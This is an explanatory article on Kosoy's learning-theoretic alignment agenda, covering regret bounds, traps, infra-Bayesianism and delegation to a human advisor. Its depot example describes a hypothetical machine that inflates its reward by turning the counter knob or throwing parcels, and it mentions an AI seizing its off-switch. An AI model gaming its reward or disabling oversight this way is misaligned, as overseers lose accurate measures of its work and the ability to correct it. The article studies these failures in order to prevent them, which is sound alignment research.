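# From delegative reinforcement learning to inferring the user's utility in Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

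## The agenda and the terms it uses

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their users want. Vanessa Kosoy set it out in July 2018 and restated it in 2023. Its goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy (2023) argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that such a theory would let researchers model a particular AI design and prove within that model whether the design is aligned.

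Kosoy takes the standard from cryptography. A proof of alignment would not make a machine safe by itself, just as a proof that a protocol is secure does not stop anybody from using a birthday as a password. It would reduce the problem to checking whether the model's assumptions hold for the machine actually built, which may require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. She would still rather check a list of stated assumptions than a chain of heuristic steps, any of which may be wrong or rest on an unstated assumption. Experiments matter too, but without a theory it is hard to tell how their results carry over to a bigger system or a different architecture.

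In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes calls this approach "desiderata-first". Researchers look for a precise criterion such that any algorithm meeting it would be safe, then look for algorithms that provably meet it. Byrnes and many other alignment researchers instead start from an algorithm that might scale up to general intelligence (today's neural networks or, in his case, the human brain's) and ask how to make it safe.

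"Learning-theoretic" refers to statistical and computational learning theory, the mathematics of how much data and computation a learner needs. In a 2023 interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described an agent broadly, as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world, and uses those models to make long-term plans. The description has to include humans because she may want to use the theory to define what it means for an AI to learn its values from a person.

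Few people work on the learning-theoretic agenda. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to worry about the dangers of AI, began to support Kosoy after she posted her early ideas online. Alexander Appel, who writes under the name "Diffractor", invented infra-Bayesianism with her, and the two make up the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher. Others, including Gergely Szűcs and several scholars Kosoy mentored, have contributed parts of the agenda.

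The theory starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to the simpler ones, updates on what it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. No computer can run it. It is also optimal only on average over its hypotheses, which doesn't guarantee that it will do well in the environment it is actually in. Much of the agenda consists of repairing AIXI, starting by adding a guarantee about the agent's actual environment.

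### Policies, rewards and regret

An agent takes an action, its environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation for every history and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, for every history, including histories that never occur. For example, a chess player's policy includes her replies to moves that no opponent will ever make.

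A *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step, here between 0 and 1. A reinforcement learner tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses the form

$$U=(1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{n}r_{n}$$

where $r_n$ is the reward at step $n$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the agent's patience. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. Take an agent that gets nothing for 100 steps and then a reward of 1 at every step for ever. With $\gamma=0.99$ it scores $0.99^{100}$, about 0.37. With $\gamma=0.999$ the same delay costs it less than a tenth of the maximum. So $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as a rough planning horizon, 100 steps in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

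A *utility function* scores whole outcomes or histories. The discounted sum of rewards is one example, but a utility function may also depend on facts that the agent never observes, such as how many people have malaria. An agent rewarded for the figure on a malaria dashboard may behave for a long time like an agent whose utility depends on the actual number of cases, but the first agent has a reason to edit the dashboard if it gets the chance.

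*Regret* measures how much an agent loses by not knowing its environment in advance. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ over a horizon of $T$ steps, it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,T)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

The first term is the expected reward of the best policy for $\mu$, the one someone who knew $\mu$ from the start would choose. The second is the expected reward of the agent's own policy. A regret bound is an upper limit on the difference. It has to hold for every environment in some stated class, since the agent doesn't know which one it is in.

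A bound is *sublinear* when it grows more slowly than $T$. Suppose the ceiling is $\sqrt{T}$. Over 100 steps the agent loses at most 10 units of reward, a tenth of a unit per step; over 10,000 steps it loses at most 100, a hundredth per step. The average loss goes to zero, so in the long run the agent does about as well as if it had known the truth all along. Kosoy uses sublinear regret as the formal meaning of the claim that an agent "learns" its environment. Linear regret, say $0.1\,T$, means that the agent goes on losing a tenth of a unit per step however long it lives. (In the discounted version the total already lies between 0 and 1, so the counterpart of sublinear growth is a regret that falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.)

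A bound on lost reward becomes a safety guarantee only if the objective is right. Byrnes gives a deliberately silly example: if the objective were "don't kill anyone", an algorithm with a proven high score could not kill many people. In the more serious version, an AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score badly on a well-chosen objective, so a proof that the AI scores well would rule out the seizure without referring specifically to off-switches.

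Byrnes doubts that this will work for powerful systems. He expects them to build their picture of the world by active, goal-directed thinking, and he argues that one would have to rule out the bad behaviour of such systems directly before one could prove any regret bound for them. Kosoy replied to a related worry, that real AI systems don't reason like Bayesians. She makes no claim about how the algorithm works internally. The bound is a property the algorithm should have, and Q-learning, a standard method that looks nothing like Bayesian updating, has such a bound. Her reply seems right, but it doesn't settle whether one must rule out the bad behaviour before proving a regret bound.

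### Traps and realizability

A trap is a state after which the agent can never perform well, so its regret grows in proportion to the horizon. If one of two buttons leads into a trap and the agent has no way to tell beforehand which one, no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both possible worlds. The delegative protocols therefore let the agent hand a risky choice to a human advisor.

A learner can also fail in a world without traps, because all of its hypotheses may be false. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to its hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. It ends up trusting a hypothesis that predicts correctly if realizability holds, but can otherwise become certain of something false.

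Somebody repeatedly draws a ball from an urn, notes its colour and puts it back. A learner gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses, that 30% of the balls are red and that 60% are, but in fact half are red. After 1,000 draws, 500 of them red, the learner's odds in favour of 60% are about $10^{29}$ to 1. Suppose the learner can also pay 0.55 before each draw for a ticket that returns 1 if the ball is red. It soon buys every time, and more evidence only makes it more confident in 60%. Somebody who knew the true proportion would decline, but the learner loses 0.05 per draw on average, so its regret grows linearly.

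Adding a third hypothesis would fix this learner, but no such fix exists for an agent in the real world. To use a hypothesis, the agent must be able to find a good policy for it, which usually means that it could also simulate the hypothesis on its own computer, and the world is far too large for that. The world also contains the computer, so a complete hypothesis would have to include a model of the machine doing the modelling. Other agents create the same circularity. If Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, neither ever finishes.

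Even unlimited computing power would not guarantee realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so a world containing a second AIXI lies outside the first one's hypotheses. Learning theory has many results for plain prediction that don't assume realizability, but Kosoy concedes that far less is understood about reinforcement learning without it.

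### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Appel's 2020 answer is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions (any mixture of two members is also a member) rather than a single distribution. A hypothesis can therefore specify some things and leave the rest open. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set.

In this version of the earlier urn example, the agent knows only that the proportion of red balls is between 0.3 and 0.6. The other balls are black. The agent has one unit to stake, may split it between the colours, and gets back whatever it staked on the colour drawn.

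| Stake | Expected return if 30% are red | Expected return if 60% are red | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on red | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| All on black | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Half on each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The expected return is linear across the range, so only the two ends need checking. With a share $x$ of the stake on red, the return is $0.7-0.4x$ at one end and $0.4+0.2x$ at the other. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $x=0.5$, so the agent splits its stake evenly and its expected return is 0.50 whatever the urn holds.

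A Bayesian who spreads her belief evenly over the range acts as if the proportion of red balls were 0.45, bets everything on black, and expects 0.55. If 60% of the balls are red, she gets 0.40, while the infra-Bayesian agent gets 0.50 by splitting its bet. If 30% are red, the split still yields 0.50, but betting everything on black would have yielded 0.70.

Over many draws, the set can contain every process in which the chance of red stays between 0.3 and 0.6 at each draw. That includes an urn that is always half red and one that somebody refills between draws by a scheme too complicated for the agent to compute. The agent can therefore cover the true process without having a separate hypothesis for it. Byrnes relays Kosoy's example of an infinite sequence of bits, where the hypothesis is that every odd-numbered bit is zero. The even-numbered bits can be anything, even uncomputable.

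Regret now compares the agent's return with the best return it could have guaranteed given the right set, instead of the best return in the true environment. Kosoy describes this as a zero-sum game against an opponent called "Murphy", who picks the worst member of the set.

Byrnes thinks that the method might require too much computation in practice; Kosoy answers that efficient algorithms exist for some simple special cases. Another doubt is why an agent should plan for the worst case at all. Kosoy conjectures that this rule can be derived from axioms, and has said that the conjecture, if true, would do much to allay that concern. Appel has since led a paper on regret bounds for models of this kind. Kosoy also complains that people mistake infra-Bayesianism for the whole agenda, when it is one notable part of it.

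### The protocols by date

The delegative protocols came before infra-Bayesianism. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), posted on 5 October 2017, presented the first version of delegative reinforcement learning. MIRI announced the workshop paper on 24 April 2019 in *New paper* (2019). An earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with an agent that cannot see its reward. In the list below, "about" marks a less certain year.

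- **2017, delegative inverse reinforcement learning:** the agent learns both the reward and the safe actions from an advisor who knows them.
- **2017 to 2019, delegative reinforcement learning:** the agent sees the reward for itself and passes risky actions to the advisor.
- **About 2019, Dialogic RL:** the agent asks the user questions to find out what the user wants.
- **About 2020, timeline-driven learning:** the agent relies on the user's own estimates of how likely a course of events is to succeed.
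- **2021, infra-Bayesian physicalism:** a framework, not yet a protocol, whose hypotheses concern the physical world and the computations that run in it.
- **2022, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance):** the AI looks for the agents behind its own existence and serves the human ones.
- **2023, physicalist superimitation (PSI):** a revised PreDCA, in which the AI works out the user's goals from the user's policy and pursues them better than the user could.
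- **By 2026, computational superimitation (COSI):** CORAL's current name for its approach of this type.

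## How delegating to an advisor avoids irreversible mistakes

### Two environments that no learner can handle alone

Kosoy uses two environments to show why an agent that learns only from its own experience cannot have low regret in every environment. In both, the agent starts in a good state and can take action $a$ or $b$. In the environment "$a$-safe", action $a$ keeps the agent in the good state, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step, and action $b$ moves it to a bad state, where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does next. In "$b$-safe", the two actions swap roles.

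Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps. An agent that knew the environment would collect a total reward of 1,000 in either one. An agent that starts with $a$ collects 1,000 in $a$-safe and nothing in $b$-safe. Randomising doesn't help, because an agent that starts with $a$ with probability $p$ has expected regret $1000(1-p)$ in $a$-safe and $1000p$ in $b$-safe. These add up to 1,000 for every $p$, so its expected regret is at least 500 in one of the environments. Over $T$ steps this becomes at least $T/2$, which is linear regret. A cleverer agent would do no better, because it sees nothing that differs between the environments until it has taken its first action, and it can't undo that action if it was wrong.

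Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it.

Most of learning theory makes assumptions that remove the problem. Some results apply only to environments without traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either return the agent to the start after each one or judge it only on what it could still achieve from its current state. In the second case, an agent that fell into the bad state at step 1 could have a perfect record from step 2 onwards, because every policy earns 0 there. Algorithms with such guarantees typically explore at random and, as Kosoy points out, eventually enter every trap they meet. That would be unacceptable in an agent that flies a spaceship or operates on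 a patient, unless it could learn in a simulator that reproduced every relevant detail of the physical world.

So the agent needs some knowledge of its environment beforehand. People already have this knowledge for any task they can do, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as mathematics. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent gets it by delegating to an advisor. Clouse studied this kind of setup in 1997, calling it "ask for help", and Kosoy contributed a regret bound for it.

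Add to the example an advisor who never enters the bad state. At step 1 the agent delegates, and the advisor chooses $a$. In $b$-safe this advisor would never have done that, so the agent's probability for $b$-safe drops from one half to zero. It plays $a$ for the remaining 999 steps and collects the full 1,000, since the delegated step pays too. In $b$-safe the same thing happens with the actions reversed. One delegated step has brought the regret down to zero in both environments. (An advisor who tossed a coin would also reveal the environment, since the agent would see the result, but half the time the result would be the trap.)

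### What the theorem assumes about the advisor

Kosoy's theorem concerns finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and actions, a reward for each state, and fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. The agent always sees the state. Besides the ordinary actions, it has a "delegate" action, written $\bot$. When the agent plays $\bot$, the advisor picks an ordinary action, which affects the environment exactly as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees the advisor's action and the next state.

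In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes suggests picturing a person and an AI taking turns at the same keyboard. A person and a robot making soup together would not fit, because they act at the same time and with different bodies.

Kosoy calls an advisor *$\epsilon$-sane* if, in every state, it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and it takes an optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$. The long-run value of an action is the best discounted total that anyone could still obtain after it, in the limit as the discount factor $\gamma$ goes to 1. The advisor may only take actions for which this limit is as high as possible.

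A sane advisor may be slow, clumsy and wasteful, because a detour of 100 steps doesn't lower the average reward in the limit. But the advisor never takes an action that permanently lowers the attainable average reward, even if only from 1 per step to 0.99. The sanity condition therefore rules out small irreversible mistakes as well as catastrophes.

The agent doesn't know the advisor's policy in advance. It starts with a list of $N$ hypotheses, each pairing a set of transition probabilities with a policy for the advisor. In each hypothesis, the advisor must be sane for the environment described by those probabilities. The agent can therefore learn which environment it is in by watching which actions the advisor takes.

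### How the agent decides when to ask

Kosoy's algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling that adds a check before every action. Posterior sampling is a standard method in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true.

1. The agent begins with equal probability on all $N$ hypotheses.
2. Every $T$ steps it draws one hypothesis and adopts an optimal policy for it.
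3. At each step it takes the action that this policy prescribes and compares it with every hypothesis still on the list. If there is even one under which the advisor would never take that action in the current state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
4. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule on the new state and, if it delegated, on the advisor's choice.
5. It strikes out every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

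If the agent rules out the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the $T$ steps it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates when none does.

If the true hypothesis is still on the list, any action that passes the check is one that the real advisor might take. The real advisor never destroys long-run value, so the action doesn't either. The agent can know this without having seen anyone try the action. Byrnes had first written that the agent restricts itself to actions it has seen the human take. Kosoy corrected him, saying that it restricts itself to actions it is fairly confident the human *could* take in this state. The difference matters in a large world, where the same state may never come up twice.

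The threshold $\eta$ keeps the agent from asking the advisor forever. Without it, even a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could stop the agent from taking an action. The threshold lets the agent take calculated risks, but the agent may discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy shows that the probability of this is at most $\eta(N-1)$.

The number of delegations is also limited because each one gives the agent information. When the agent delegates over an action, there is usually some hypothesis, with probability at least $\eta$, under which the advisor takes that action more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, and another, also with probability at least $\eta$, under which the advisor never takes it. Watching the advisor therefore yields, on average, information of order $\eta\epsilon$. The total information the agent can gain is at most $\ln N$, the entropy of a uniform distribution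 over $N$ hypotheses, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$.

A panel with three buttons illustrates the whole procedure. One button lights a green lamp and gives a reward of 1 for that step. Another lights an amber lamp and gives a reward of 0.5. The third lights a red lamp, gives no reward and locks the panel permanently. The agent knows the reward for each lamp but not which button lights which lamp, so it has six hypotheses. The advisor lights the amber lamp nine times in ten and the green lamp one time in ten, and never lights the red lamp.

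The agent delegates, and the advisor most likely presses amber. That leaves two hypotheses, which disagree about which of the other two buttons is green and which is red. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the best button under it is one the advisor would never press under the other, so the agent keeps delegating until the advisor presses green. On average, the advisor presses amber nine times first, each time earning 0.5 less than green would. From then on the agent presses green by itself. Over 1,000 steps it collects about 995.5, while the advisor alone would have collected 550.

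### Regret against the best policy, not against the advisor

Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy for the given reward in the true environment. In the panel example, the agent's regret is 4.5 and the advisor's is 450. The agent learns from the advisor which buttons are safe, and from the reward which safe button is best.

Plaut and colleagues instead measure performance against the mentor's, and they note that Kosoy's agent can approach optimal reward even with a suboptimal mentor. Delegating at every step would not achieve this. In Kosoy's example of a set of slot machines, pulling a lever is never irreversible, so even an advisor who pulls levers at random counts as sane. An agent that always defers to such an advisor loses a fixed amount of reward per step forever.

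The advisor still limits what the agent can do. If the advisor would never take an optimal action in some state, that action will never pass the check there, which is why the sanity condition includes the probability $\epsilon$. But the agent can choose good actions more reliably than the advisor. If the advisor gets each step of a 20-step plan right one time in ten, it would carry out the whole plan once in $10^{20}$ attempts, while the agent carries it out every time once it has learned the environment.

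### The bound

Averaged over the $N$ hypotheses, the regret of Kosoy's agent is at most

$$C\left(\eta N+\frac{\bar t}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{\eta H}}+\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal A|\Big)\frac{T\ln N}{\eta^{2}H}\right).$$

Here $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the planning horizon, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. The quantity $\bar t$ is how much reward the agent can lose from a *recoverable* mistake, averaged over the hypotheses and measured in units of one step's full reward. Each term accounts for one way of losing reward.

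| Term | Where the loss comes from |
|---|---|
| $\eta N$ | The agent may strike out the true hypothesis. |
| $\bar t/T$ | The agent changes plans every $T$ steps, and each change can leave it in a worse but recoverable position. |
| The square root | The agent follows the policy of a wrong hypothesis until the evidence exposes the error. |
| The last term | The agent delegates, and the advisor may act suboptimally. |

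The designer chooses $\eta$ and $T$. A small $\eta$ makes the agent cautious, which shrinks the risk of losing the truth but makes the agent delegate more. A large $T$ means fewer changes of plan but more time on each wrong one. Kosoy lets $\eta$ shrink in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ grow in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. All the terms then shrink at the same rate, and for every hypothesis on the list, provided $\gamma$ is close enough to 1,

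$$\mathrm{Reg}(\gamma)<C\left(N^{6}\ln N\,\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal A|\Big)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

A sufficiently patient agent therefore does nearly as well as possible. In her 2017 post on the "merely sane" advisor, Kosoy translates the same rate into undiscounted terms, where the total loss over $n$ steps grows like $n^{3/4}$. The number of delegations grows only like the fourth root of the planning horizon, so the share of steps on which the agent delegates goes to zero.

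The convergence is slow, though, since dividing the bound by ten requires a horizon ten thousand times longer. The factor in front is also large. Even with $C$ set to 1, the panel with three buttons would need a horizon of more than a million steps before the bound fell below 1, the worst regret possible, although the agent actually loses less than half a percent over 1,000 steps. With 1,000 hypotheses, ten actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, the horizon would have to exceed $10^{20}$ steps. Ten yes-or-no questions about the world are enough to generate 1,000 hypotheses. The theorem therefore establishes that low regret is possible in principle despite traps, but its bound is too loose to predict how long a real system would take.

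### Limits of the result

Kosoy restricts her analysis to finite sets of hypotheses, states and actions. The 2017 post has a version for a countably infinite list of hypotheses, but it gives no rate. The algorithm must also compute a Bayesian posterior over its list, which Plaut and colleagues call intractable without strong assumptions. The number of states does not appear in Kosoy's theorem, although it may enter indirectly through $\bar t$. Plaut and colleagues, however, say that her bound grows linearly with the number of states.

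Kosoy's result depends heavily on the agent's list of hypotheses being finite. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. An advisor helps only if the agent can generalise from what the advisor does. Kosoy's agent generalises through its hypotheses, and the true one has to be among them. Plaut and colleagues (2025) instead assume that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in similar states, which lets them handle infinitely many states. But their guarantee only brings the agent up to the mentor's level, and it weakens quickly as the states get more complicated to describe.

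Another limit is that the algorithm is not "anytime". The designer has to fix $\eta$ and $T$ for a particular discount factor before the agent starts. If an agent tuned for a horizon of 10,000 steps runs for a hundred million, it will keep ruling out hypotheses at the original threshold, which is less cautious than the longer horizon requires.

One of the proofs assumes that the agent can reach every state from the starting state, which only removes states that the agent could never reach anyway. In a comment on the 2017 post, Michael Cohen suspected a more basic restriction, that the result covers only *ergodic* environments, in which one can get from any state to any other. Such environments have no traps, so the theorem would be pointless. But the theorem also covers $a$-safe, which is not ergodic because the agent can reach the bad state from the good one and cannot get back.

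### How much the advisor has to understand

The 2017 post also covers *corrupt* states, in which the reward signal and the advisor are no longer reliable, for instance because somebody tampered with them. Kosoy requires that the advisor, starting from an uncorrupted state, never takes an action that could lead to a corrupt one, and that some nearly optimal action also avoids corrupt states. She can then treat corruption as another trap, and the regret bound has the same rate as before. MIRI lists this as an advantage of the approach and adds that the same mechanism protects the agent from harmful changes to its own code.

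Kosoy concedes in the post that the requirement is unrealistic for humans. Because the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe, the requirement also rules out the use she cares about most, an AI that prevents a catastrophe people cannot prevent. She later worked out a variant in which the advisor may lose long-run value at a low rate while a danger persists.

Her example for the variant, a secret string of binary digits, shows that an advisor only has to recognise a good plan, even one they could never have found. A catastrophe can happen at any step until somebody enters the right string and confirms it, and confirming a wrong string causes it. The advisor types and deletes at random but can recognise the right string once it is complete. With 30 digits and a risk of one in 24 million per step, the advisor alone would need about a billion steps and would almost certainly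 be too late. If the agent has narrowed the string down to ten candidates, it can type each one in and leave the confirmation to the advisor. This takes a few thousand steps at most, so the risk stays around one in ten thousand.

It can also be difficult for an advisor to recognize catastrophic actions. When Kosoy published the agenda in 2018, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor asked in the comments why anyone should assume such an advisor exists. To judge which actions are catastrophic, the advisor would have to understand much of the AI's decision-making, including its model of the world, and Taylor asked whether the AI would have to be highly transparent for this to be possible.

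Kosoy partly agreed. An advisor who acts sanely when left alone may not know how to continue something the AI has begun, because they can't see the AI's reasons. She proposed that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning and that the diary count as part of the environment. The AI imitates what the advisor might do, so it would keep the diary too, and the advisor could use it to continue the AI's work.

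Taylor answered that the AI also changes the world outside the diary. Suppose it is carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, and the advisor doesn't understand reactors. The AI could write the plan into the diary first, but that would just be a form of transparency. Kosoy agreed, but said the interesting part was where the transparency comes from. The advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors. The AI acts only as the advisor might, so it wouldn't either, and nobody would have to design a separate tool to make it transparent.

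In the algorithm, this reply depends on what counts as a single action. Suppose an action is one keystroke in the diary. People make mistakes when they write, so a string of keystrokes that the advisor might plausibly make can add up to a lucid but mistaken proof that the reactor is safe. The proof does no damage until somebody acts on it, because someone can still cross it out. The theorem therefore applies only if the advisor would never act on the mistaken proof after reading it.

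Now suppose a single action is a whole diary entry. The agent can count on being able to write the correct explanation only if the advisor would write it with probability greater than $\epsilon$, and someone who doesn't understand reactors would almost never write it. If the chance is one in $10^{100}$, the factor in front of the regret bound grows by about $10^{25}$.

A form of Taylor's objection still applies. The sanity condition covers every state, including those the advisor would never have reached without the AI, and the diary helps only as far as the advisor can tell good explanations from bad ones. Kosoy wrote that the idea still needed formal analysis.

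She has also suggested defining traps relative to the advisor's beliefs instead of the true environment, so that the advisor would only have to avoid what looks irreversible to them. The guarantee would be weaker, because the agent would do as well as possible only according to the advisor's beliefs. If the advisor wrongly trusted the reactor design, the agent would too. The 2019 theorem doesn't cover this version, because uncertainty over several finite environments of the required kind is not itself such an environment.

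### What the theorem takes as given

- The true environment and the advisor's true policy appear together on a finite list of hypotheses.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent always sees the state.
- The advisor is available at every step, and an action has the same effects whoever takes it. (Kosoy acknowledged in 2018 that a person may be too slow for this, and will at least remember what they did.)
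- In every state, the advisor avoids irreversible loss and takes an optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.
- The designer knows the planning horizon in advance.
- The agent knows the reward function, which is the same under every hypothesis.

The condition on the advisor also depends on the reward function, because "loss" and "optimal" both refer to it. Suppose the reward is a factory's output and the optimal action is to dump waste in the river. A conscientious advisor would never do that, so it would not count as sane.

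## Where the reward comes from in delegative protocols

Regret is the difference between the most reward an agent could have collected and the reward it did collect. Both amounts are measured by the same reward function, so if that function doesn't measure what the user wants, an agent can satisfy a regret bound, or even have zero regret, without doing anything useful.

### A machine that can turn its own counter

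A machine sorts parcels in a depot for a user who cares only about the parcels. At each step it can try to sort one parcel. It succeeds 80% of the time, and each success moves a counter up by one. The machine gets a reward of 1 whenever the counter goes up. The counter also has a knob that lets a technician reset it by hand, and the machine can reach this knob and use it to move the counter up by one at every step.

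The table gives average results over 10,000 steps. Turning the knob every time gives the highest counter total, 10,000, but continuing to sort gets the most work done, 8,000 parcels.

| Policy | Counter | Parcels sorted | Regret by the counter | Regret by the work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sort | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Always turn the knob | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Sort for 500 steps, then turn the knob | 9,900 | 400 | 100 | 7,600 |

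The policy in the last row sorts as much as a regret bound of $\sqrt{T}$ allows. Each attempt to sort loses 0.2 on average by the counter, so an agent that may lose at most $\sqrt{T}$ can make at most $5\sqrt{T}$ attempts. It sorts at most $4\sqrt{T}$ parcels, so its regret measured by the work done is at least $0.8\,T-4\sqrt{T}$, which is linear. Proving that the machine learns to maximise its reward therefore also proves that it neglects the parcels.

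### The advisor as a guard against tampering

Delegation seems to fix this. Suppose the advisor is a depot worker who never touches the knob. Before every action, the agent checks whether the worker might take it. Turning the knob fails the check, so the agent either sorts or delegates to the worker, who sorts. Nobody has to define cheating for the agent or list the ways to cheat.

That is the best argument for leaving the reward as it is and relying on the advisor, but the basic 2019 theorem doesn't cover this worker. Like the factory advisor who won't dump waste in the river, the worker isn't sane in Kosoy's sense, because turning the knob is the only optimal action as measured by the counter.

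Kosoy introduced corrupt states in 2017, and the reward signal only has to be reliable in states that aren't corrupt. If every state after somebody turns the knob counts as corrupt, then regret can refer to the true reward, which here is the number of parcels sorted, and the worker does take optimal actions by that measure. The regret bound then limits how many parcels go unsorted.

The defence works only if the worker never tampers. Suppose the worker bumps the knob once in a thousand steps while reaching for a shelf. The machine eventually learns that the worker might turn the knob, so the action passes the check, and since it yields more reward than sorting, the machine does it at every step. The defence also fails if the worker tampers without recognising it. If the counter jumps whenever somebody opens the depot door, the machine will keep opening the door.

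The counter must also measure the right thing when nobody tampers with it. Suppose it counts every parcel that lands in any bin, and the worker, when tired, throws one parcel in fifty into the nearest bin. A thrown parcel always lands, but only one in ten belongs in that bin. Throwing earns a reward of 1 per step and careful sorting earns 0.8, so the machine throws everything and gets about 1,000 parcels out of 10,000 into the right bin, while the worker would have got nearly 8,000. Delegative reinforcement learning lets an agent choose better than its advisor among the actions the advisor might take, but only as measured by the counter.

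One could classify throwing a parcel into the wrong bin as corruption, but then the worker must never do it. Kosoy recognised in 2018 that this requirement was too strict. She wanted a version in which corruption comes in degrees and happens at a low rate even when the advisor is in charge, and which limits how far the agent may depart from the advisor's usual behaviour.

### Learning the reward from what the advisor does

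Kosoy's earlier protocol, described in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, needs no counter. The advisor knows the environment and the reward function, and the agent knows neither. The advisor supplies only actions, and the agent infers from them what the advisor wants and what is safe. This is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a person and a machine work towards the same reward but only the person knows what it is.

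Suppose the advisor in the depot follows a "softmax" rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^{3v}$, where $v$ is the value of that action to them. Better actions are then more likely, but none is impossible. If the advisor wants parcels sorted, an attempt to sort is worth 0.8 and a turn of the knob is worth nothing, so they sort about 92% of the time. If they want the counter to go up, they sort only about 35% of the time. The agent starts with even odds, delegates ten times and sees ten attempts to sort. The odds are now about 13,000 to 1 that the advisor wants parcels sorted, so the agent has no reason to touch the knob. If the advisor had turned the knob once in those ten steps, the odds would still be about 670 to 1.

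The inference works because the agent assumes that the advisor's actions closely reflect what they want. At every step, the advisor must be more likely to take the best action than any other. Their choices must also become more sensitive to losses of total utility as the planning horizon $t$ grows. If $\beta$ measures this sensitivity, the theorem requires $\beta$ to grow faster than $t^{2/3}$.

A commenter on the post explained the exponent. The agent acts by itself when it expects to lose less than about $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/3}$ by doing so, and these losses add up to at most about $\beta^{-1}t^{2/3}$ over $t$ steps. It delegates at most about $t^{2/3}$ times, or 10,000 times in a million steps, and each time the advisor's imperfect choice loses about $\beta^{-1}$, which gives the same total. Both losses vanish if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$. The softmax advisor in the depot easily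 meets this condition, because a single reward is about $1/t$ of the total utility, so a factor of 3 per reward corresponds to $\beta=3t$.

People with bad habits don't meet this condition. The advisor at the panel with three buttons pressed amber nine times in ten, although green gave twice the reward. An agent that had to infer the reward from those presses would conclude that the advisor wanted amber. It could correct for the advisor's occasional lapses, but it would adopt their usual mistake, pressing amber, as a goal.

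*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also allows for corruption, in which somebody sabotages the channel between the advisor and the agent, manipulates the advisor, or takes the advisor's place. The advisor must behave as if, once any of these had happened, the agent would do the worst possible thing forever. Kosoy says this requirement is generally much too strong, because by then the agent may know enough to detect the corruption and continue without the advisor. She also calls the overall assumption about the advisor unrealistically strong.

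In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy asks less of the advisor and gives the agent the reward instead, so the advisor's preference for amber doesn't mislead it. In the 2019 paper, which MIRI announced with the subtitle "Learning to avoid traps with a little help", the advisor helps only with avoiding traps, by supplying examples of safe behaviour. Somebody else has to supply a correct reward function.

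### Four ways to convey values

When Kosoy set out her agenda in 2018, she treated the source of the reward as a separate problem and compared four ways a person could convey values to an AI.

| Mechanism | What the person supplies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Formal communication | A utility function, a reward signal or judgements of hypothetical situations, in a format with a fixed meaning | Values are hard to describe precisely, and the signal can become corrupt |
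| Informal communication | Natural language | The AI has to learn what the words mean |
| Demonstration | Their own behaviour | People can only demonstrate preferences they are able to satisfy |
| Reverse engineering | A complete specification of themselves, such as an uploaded brain | Probably unrealistic, though useful for thought experiments |

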